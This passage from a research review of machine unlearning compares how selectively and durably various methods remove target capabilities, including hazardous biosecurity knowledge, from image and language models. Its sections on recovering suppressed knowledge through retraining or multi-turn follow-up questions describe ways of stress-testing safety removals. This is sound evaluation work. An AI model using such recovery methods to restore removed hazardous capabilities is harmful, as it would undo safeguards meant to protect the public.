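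A target's difficulty also depends on the model, so researchers can't measure it once and use the result for every model. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, castle's coefficient was 0.72 instead of 0.27. ESD erased 75–78% of dog on three models, but it kept 94% of the neighbors on Stable Diffusion, 77% on SDXL and 36% on FLUX. ESD needed different settings on each model, which may explain some of the difference.

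### Is a labrador a neighbor of a dog?

The neighbors for dog were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. These are all dogs, so a developer who wanted a model to stop drawing dogs would want them gone too. STEREO's 2% would then be a success, and ESD's 94% would mean that the removal had hardly worked. The classifier adds to the problem, because a picture it labels "labrador" can count as a successful erasure of dog.

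Most of the other targets have the same problem. Bear's neighbors include grizzlies and polar bears, and snake's include cobras and pythons. Wang and colleagues list snake as one of two targets that some method could remove cleanly, because ESD erased 98% of it and kept 81% of the neighbors. But cobras and pythons are snakes, so keeping them could also count as a failure to remove the target.

Some of the relation between overlap and damage may therefore come from how the neighbors were chosen. Castle's neighbors are mostly other kinds of building, while dog's are all part of the target. Horse has a mixture, with donkeys and zebras alongside mares and foals. A better test would compare only neighbors outside the target, where any loss is collateral damage.

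### When must a training step do damage?

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, studied a single training step instead of a finished model. They worked out when a small step that removes enough of the target must also raise the average loss on retained data.

Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $g_R$ the gradient of the loss on retained data. The step may move the weights by a distance of at most $d$ and must raise the target's loss by at least $Q$. Plain gradient ascent moves along $g_T$, which harms the retained data whenever the two gradients point in partly the same direction. But the step can instead move at a right angle to $g_R$, which leaves the retained loss unchanged to a first approximation. If $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, the best such step raises the target's loss by $d\,\lVert g_T\rVert \sin\phi$. Damage is unavoidable only if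 this is less than $Q$, which means

$$\cos\phi > \sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad q = \frac{Q}{d\,\lVert g_T\rVert} .$$

Here $q$ is the required rise as a share of the largest rise a step of that length could achieve. If the step must achieve 10% of the maximum, damage is unavoidable only when the cosine is above 0.995. At 50% the limit is 0.87, and at 90% it is 0.44.

Suppose the target's gradient has a length of 2, the retained data's gradient $g_R$ has a length of 1, and their dot product is 0.8, so the cosine is 0.4. With plain gradient ascent, the retained loss rises by a fifth as much as the target's. A step of the same length at a right angle to $g_R$ achieves 92% of the removal with no first-order damage. Nearly all the damage from plain ascent is therefore the method's fault, even though the gradients overlap.

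If the forget and retain data are identical, the cosine between their gradients is 1, and every step that helps forgetting also damages retention. Chen and colleagues tested intermediate cases on an image classifier by replacing part of the forget set with randomly chosen images to make it more like the retained data. The dot product of the gradients rose almost linearly with the share replaced, and it became harder to forget and retain at the same time with every method they compared.

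In a test on Llama-2-7B, the dot product was about 50% higher when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set. This larger overlap made the task harder, but the paper's own method still raised the loss on the forget set and lowered it on the retain set, so damage was not unavoidable.

The condition covers only one small step and the average loss on retained data. A step can leave the average unchanged while harming one neighbor and helping another. Protecting many neighbors separately leaves fewer harmless directions. Chen and colleagues also found that the gradients became more similar as unlearning continued, so a run that starts without damage may cause damage later.

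### Examples close to the forget set lose more

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned models with retrained ones to find out where unlearning does unnecessary damage.

They first analyzed linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. After gradient ascent on one deleted example with features $x_f$, the squared error on a retained example with features $x_q$ exceeds the retrained model's by approximately

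$$C\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2 ,$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the retained example. If all the feature vectors have the same length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much extra error as an example with a similarity of 0.3.

In an idealized analysis of a simple classifier, training on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set restores the right predictions for every retained training example. However, the classifier can still misclassify new examples similar to the forget set.

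Dolgova and Stich then removed half the couch pictures from the training data of a 100-class image classifier. The table compares gradient ascent with their method, Local Teacher Distillation, which trains a small model on retained pictures similar to the removed ones, then relabels the removed pictures with that model's predictions.

| Model | Deleted couches | Retained couches | All retained pictures |
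|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 98.6% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4% | 97.4% | 99.4% |

Gradient ascent removed less of its target and lowered the model's accuracy on the remaining couches by a third. Almost all of that loss was avoidable, since the retrained model and the one from the new method both still recognized those couches. The method was therefore to blame, even though the targets were as close to their neighbors as possible because they belonged to the same class.

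Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found the same pattern in a language model. They measured how far each retained example was from the forget set in the model's representations, and how much the model's answer changed after unlearning. Answers changed more for examples closer to the forget set.

This damage was also partly avoidable. When Xu and colleagues made nearby examples appear more often in the retain training, performance on neighboring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the score for forgotten facts changed by half a point or less. The damage to an example therefore depends on the training as well as on how close the example is to the target.

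### Does overlap cause damage in language models?

Wang and colleagues tested no language models, and their image targets were all everyday objects. The most direct evidence for language models comes from Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They varied the overlap and kept the target, data and unlearning methods the same.

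Six small models were trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The training method let biology articles update only a small set of weights reserved for them, and switched those weights off for a tenth of the other articles. Each model was trained this way for a different share of its steps: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. By three measures, biology overlapped less with other subjects in models that had more of this training.

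Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model and compared the models at the same rise in loss on biology text. With two of the methods, RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the loss on retained text rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and within the margin of error. Damage was greater in medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the retain set left out, than in the retained subjects.

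This is good evidence that overlap causes damage, because the models differed only in how they were trained. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may also have changed something else. The models had 254 million weights, far fewer than the models people use, and the results are losses on text instead of scores on capability tests. The method again mattered more than the overlap, since RMU did about a hundredth as much damage as the third method.

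Studies of larger models show that difficulty varies between targets, though none changes the overlap directly. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), Su, Shah and Le made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each and ran the same methods on all of them. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the removed passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on unrelated ones.

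Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. They measured it as the rise in log perplexity on a set of test passages divided by the rise on the forget set. A simple statistical model estimated this ratio, mostly from how similar the two sets of text were. It explained about 82% of the variation for subjects it had not trained on, and the best model explained 71% for one more subject held out for a final test. Each combination of unlearning method and language model would need its own predictor, but the measurements required for a prediction are simple.

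Similarity of meaning is an imperfect guide to overlap. Unlearning a fact about one capital city, such as Paris, strongly affects a similar fact about another, such as Madrid, but in *RepSelect* (2026) it affected facts like "water contains hydrogen" only 7–10% as much as the fact being removed. German and Spanish translations of the removed fact changed about half as much as the original, and Russian and Portuguese translations changed only weakly. A translation can therefore overlap less with the original fact than a different fact with similar wording does.

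Some targets are also harder to remove than others. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) sorted examples by which internal pathways a language model used for them. Across five methods, forget sets of difficult examples lowered the effectiveness of unlearning by 14.1 points, and sets of easy ones raised it by 3.3. If a method has to run at a higher strength to remove a difficult target, it is likely to damage neighboring capabilities more too.

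A convincing test of the coefficient in language models would repeat the image experiment with larger models and with neighbors that exclude anything belonging to the target. Researchers would measure the overlap for perhaps twenty bodies of knowledge, publish a predicted order of difficulty, and then use several methods to remove each one to the same level. If the predicted order held for most methods and for a second model, overlap would be a useful guide. If each method had its own order, difficulty would depend on the combination of method and target, and no single overlap score could describe it.

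### Reporting a ratio with something to compare it to

A selectivity ratio for one method on one target can't show whether the method or the target is responsible for the damage. The simplest remedy is to compare methods on the same target in the same model. If two teams have studied different targets, as often happens, each can run a standard reference method alongside its own, as chemists do when they test celecoxib next to a new compound.

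Suppose method J removes 90% of one target and 10% of its neighbor, while method K removes 90% of a different target and 30% of that target's neighbor. J looks three times as selective. But if a reference method would have removed 12% of the first neighbor and 60% of the second, then J hardly improves on the reference, while K halves the damage. K may be the better method, applied to a harder target.

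The reference method needs to be tuned as carefully as the new one, or any new method will look good. A weak reference is also a poor guide to how much damage is avoidable. In the couch experiment, using gradient ascent as the reference would have made almost any method look selective, while the retrained model showed that hardly any of the damage was necessary. Where retraining takes too much compute, the best result from several good methods gives an upper limit on the unavoidable damage.

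A measure of overlap takes less work than a second series of runs, and a team can compute it before removing anything. Candidates include the entanglement coefficient and the cosine between the target's and the neighbor's gradients. Teams should report either one with the layer, texts and neighbors they used, since castle's coefficient changed from 0.27 to 0.77 when only the step changed. For now, overlap is more useful for ranking targets within one model than for deciding how much damage to excuse.

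## Does selectivity hold when someone tries to recover the capability?

A method can beat a well-tuned reference on a difficult target and still only suppress the capability, leaving it in the model's weights. The selectivity ratio depends only on the model's outputs, so suppression can score as well as real removal. It may even score better, because a small change that blocks certain answers can leave neighboring capabilities almost untouched. The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, since further training can restore suppressed knowledge.

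### A second curve, measured after retraining

A team can separate the two cases by giving every altered model the same fixed amount of retraining on material related to the target, then testing the target again. The original model and a model that never had the capability need the same retraining, because both may improve too. Let $a^+(s)$ be the target score after retraining a model altered at strength $s$, and let $a^+_{\text{never}}$ be the score of the retrained model that never had the capability. The fraction still lost is

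$$f^+(s) = \frac{a^+(0) - a^+(s)}{a^+(0) - a^+_{\text{never}}} .$$

In this invented example, methods L and M look identical until the retraining.

| Model | Target score | Score after retraining | Fraction lost | Fraction still lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Method L | 30% | 66% | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Method M | 30% | 40% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Never had the capability | 25% | 35% | 1 | 1 |

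Repeating this at several strengths gives a second dose-response curve with its own half-loss strength. Suppose a method halves the target at a strength of 100 and the neighbor at 1,000, but it takes a strength of 400 for the target to still be halved after retraining. The ordinary selectivity ratio is then 10, and the durable one is 2.5. The neighbor's half-loss strength should be measured before retraining, because people will use the model in that state and retraining might repair some of the damage to the neighbor.

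Every removal looks durable if there is too little retraining. But too much retraining teaches the capability even to the model that never had it, which shrinks the denominator. If that model reached 65% in the example, a one-point error in a score would move the result by 0.2. The retraining material also has to exclude the facts in the test, or the test will measure new learning instead of recovery.

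### Identical outputs, different recovery

Lee and colleagues, whose Korean and arithmetic experiments supplied some of the measured curves, showed how little can be learned from a model's outputs. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost the same. Judged by any test of outputs, this removed Korean nearly perfectly, with no collateral damage.

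When Lee and colleagues retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model had kept knowledge of Korean in its weights, and the third model did not acquire that knowledge by copying predictions.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Lee and colleagues next replaced the English-only teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, the only kind of teacher a developer would normally have. The fresh students again relearned the target much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the target data.

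Training a fresh model takes a lot of compute, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. If $\theta_u$ are the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the damaged model is

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N .$$

Distillation from the undamaged model then restores the damaged model's ordinary abilities. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 slowed relearning but made distillation take longer. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the compute. In effect, $\alpha$ is a dose that controls durability, separate from the dose that lowers the target score.

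The results were weaker on a more realistic task. With Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, the procedure improved durability but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

### Updates that avoid shared features

Distillation makes a removal last by replacing the weights, while another approach is to choose the original update more carefully. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) draws on hundreds of small experiments in which almost every method raised the loss on the forget set, but retraining usually restored the knowledge at once. MUDMAN changes a weight only where the forgetting and retaining updates would move it in the same direction. It also normalizes the updates and trains against a simulated attempt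 to recover the knowledge. It outperformed TAR, an earlier method designed for durability, with the drop in MMLU limited to one percentage point. Because MUDMAN combines three techniques, this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from selectivity.

*RepSelect* offers a more specific explanation. The paper splits the activations on hazardous biology text into independent directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. The top-ranked directions mostly represented features that also appear in ordinary text, such as the words "virus" and "the". In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 50 directions accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless biology text. Among the directions analyzed, those same 50 received 34% of the weight change from retraining and 33–41% of the change from four older unlearning methods. If unlearning and retraining change the same features,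 retraining can easily undo the removal, and the removal also damages whatever else depends on those features.

The RepSelect method therefore shrinks its update along the strongest directions before applying it, which leaves about 6% of the change in the top 50 directions. The researchers compared it with five older methods on three models and five targets, stopping each method when the KL divergence on Wikipedia text passed 0.01. After retraining, RepSelect had reduced the probability of the target answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method.

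That comparison combines selectivity with durability, and the detailed results help separate them. The table gives the average per-token probabilities of the correct answers to biosecurity questions in Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns use zero as the floor.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining | Fraction lost | Fraction still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% | – | – |
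| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Most of NPO's small effect survived the attempt to recover the capability. RepSelect's advantage here is mainly greater selectivity, since it removed far more of the capability within the same damage limit.

The pattern was different when the target was a tendency to give advice on harming animals. Before retraining, NPO lowered the probability of the harmful answers from 15.6% to 12.4%, slightly more than RepSelect, which lowered it to 12.8%. Retraining completely reversed the older methods' effect, while RepSelect kept a reduction of about 13% relative to the retrained original model.

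The nearest published example of a second curve comes from a test in which researchers varied the limit on damage, measured by KL divergence. As the limit rose from 0.003 to 0.3, the probability of the biosecurity answers after retraining fell from 7.7% to 0.5% with RepSelect, but stayed above 11% with every older method. RepSelect also lowered the model's MMLU score from 71% to 61% at a limit of 0.1 and to 49% at 0.3. Since random guessing scores 25%, the last setting removed nearly half of the model's general ability, so the most durable removal was not very selective.

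MMLU and Wikipedia text are also distant controls. Ordinary biology text is a closer one, and the overlap between the model's continuations and the real ones fell only from 31.3% to 30.8% there at the standard limit. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model also retains closely related knowledge, such as general virology.

### Resistance through rigid behavior

A follow-up question is sometimes enough to recover an answer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) asked unlearned models WMDP biosecurity questions and then prompted them to revise their answers. One version of the follow-up told the model when it was wrong, while another only asked it to reconsider. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

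| Model | First answer correct | Correct after being told of errors | Correct after reconsidering | Wrong answers changed when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 83.0% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 98.6% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 31.9% | 26.8% | 17.6% |

The NPO model at first seemed to be guessing. A model that was guessing would reach about 50% after learning which answers were wrong, because each error rules out one of the four options. The NPO model reached 70%, so it still had much of the knowledge. Asking it to reconsider nearly doubled its score, even though this gave it no information about the correct answer.

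RMU looks much more durable, but that may be because the model seldom changed its answer at all, as the last column shows. Similarly, when Pan and Wang raised the learning rate of gradient ascent and NPO, the models recovered fewer answers, and the share of answers they changed approached zero. Stronger unlearning made the models more resistant to recovery partly by making them unresponsive to correction.

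Rigidity only partly explains RMU's results. When Pan and Wang prevented the models from repeating a wrong answer, the RMU model chose correctly 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while the NPO model chose correctly 60% of the time. The RMU model's knowledge was therefore hard to reach through conversation, but it may still have been there.

A team can check for rigidity by asking the same kind of follow-up question about neighboring subjects. If a model that has lost hazardous virology also stops correcting its mistakes in immunology, that is collateral damage that a test with single questions would miss.

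### Withholding or isolating knowledge during pretraining

A developer who plans ahead can keep the target capability out of most of the weights. Data filtering does this by removing documents about the target before training, so the model never learns from them and there is nothing to suppress.

Deciding which documents to remove is difficult because a narrow filter misses relevant passages in other documents and a broad one discards useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. The filter removed more than 8% of the training data.

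Their alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves weights for the target, much like the training that Wybitul and colleagues used to separate biology from other subjects. Training on unlabeled documents can change all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Reserving weights for the target tolerates missing labels because, once those weights begin to specialize, unlabeled documents about the target mostly change them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. When 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) was unlabeled, the final model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens, whereas with filtering it would have learned from all 144 million.

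They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM had the highest loss on biology, and its loss on the three related subjects was between those of the two filters. It needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

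Durability was measured by how much biology text each model needed to match an ordinary model. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models 92 million each. Part of SGTM's result reflects its slightly weaker general performance. In the later stages, SGTM recovered at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model stopped early at the same general loss.

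*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) isolates several capabilities in one model. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes trains the shared weights. A developer can then switch off any combination of modules for a given group of users.

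#### Tradeoff curves without an unlearning dose

Shilov and colleagues plot biology loss against general loss throughout training. SGTM has higher biology loss than both filters at every level of general loss, but the points are training checkpoints, not different strengths of removal. An early checkpoint has high biology loss partly because it has learned little of anything.

To get a tradeoff curve for filtering, a developer has to train a new model at each filter breadth. GRAM has a comparable setting, the probability that restricted text also trains the shared weights. Roland and colleagues varied it in small models trained on children's stories, treating a few topics as restricted. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so an ordinary model scores 1.

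| Chance of training shared weights | Other stories | Topics left on | Topics switched off | Switched off, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Stronger isolation made the removal deeper and more durable, but it also weakened the abilities that were supposed to remain.

With GRAM, unlike filtering, the dose can also be varied after training. Roland and colleagues did this by multiplying a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they turned the virology module down, the model's virology score fell steadily from about 0.98, while its score on general text stayed level and never approached half-loss. This is a proper dose-response curve, but they did not test close neighbors of virology this way or retrain the models at intermediate settings.

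#### Putting them on the same report

A method with only one setting can still appear as a single point beside an unlearning curve. The report would give the fraction of the target capability lost before and after retraining, and how much of each neighboring capability was lost relative to an ordinary model trained with the same compute. Readers could then compare the method with an unlearning method at the same level of removal.

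The story experiment has enough data for an example. The filtered models never saw the removed topics, so they provide the floor. MaxEnt is one of the unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues also tested.

| Method | Score on other stories | Fraction of target lost | Fraction still lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

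MaxEnt did no more damage to the other stories than filtering did, and it seemed to have removed most of the target before retraining, but hardly any of that removal lasted. The estimate of how much lasted is imprecise, since the uncertainty in MaxEnt's score allows anything from none to about half. It also assumes that retraining leaves an ordinary model's score at 1.

Roland and colleagues found that filtering and GRAM became more resistant to retraining as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But they used the same amount of retraining text at every size, which was a much smaller share of what the larger models had read. More retraining would probably recover part of the capability even from a filtered model. Filtering and SGTM also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt.

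### Do selectivity and durability rise together?

Selectivity sometimes holds when someone tries to recover the capability, but high selectivity in a model's outputs doesn't reliably show that the removal will last. The clearest counterexample is the bilingual model that copied an English-only one, which relearned Korean quickly even though its outputs had been almost ideal.

The evidence for a link is better when selectivity refers to which internal features an update changes. RepSelect restricted updates to one band of directions at a time. On biosecurity, updates confined to the weaker directions removed more of the target within the damage limit and also left less for retraining to recover. But when the target was advice on harming animals, in Qwen3.5 9B, updates to the stronger directions removed more at first, yet less of the target stayed removed after retraining. Longer runs showed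 the same pattern. Most of this evidence comes from one research group, and its largest model had about 16 billion weights.

A removal can also last because the model learns poorly in general. In the story experiment, a modular design called DEMix had the lowest score on the removed topics after retraining, at 0.30, but its score on the other stories was only 0.25.

A direct test would be to remove a capability to the same level with a dozen methods, measure the damage to closely related capabilities, and then retrain every model by the same amount. If the models with the least damage also regained the least of the removed capability, and the ranking held for several target capabilities, developers could use selectivity to predict durability. Without that evidence, they need to measure both selectivity and durability.
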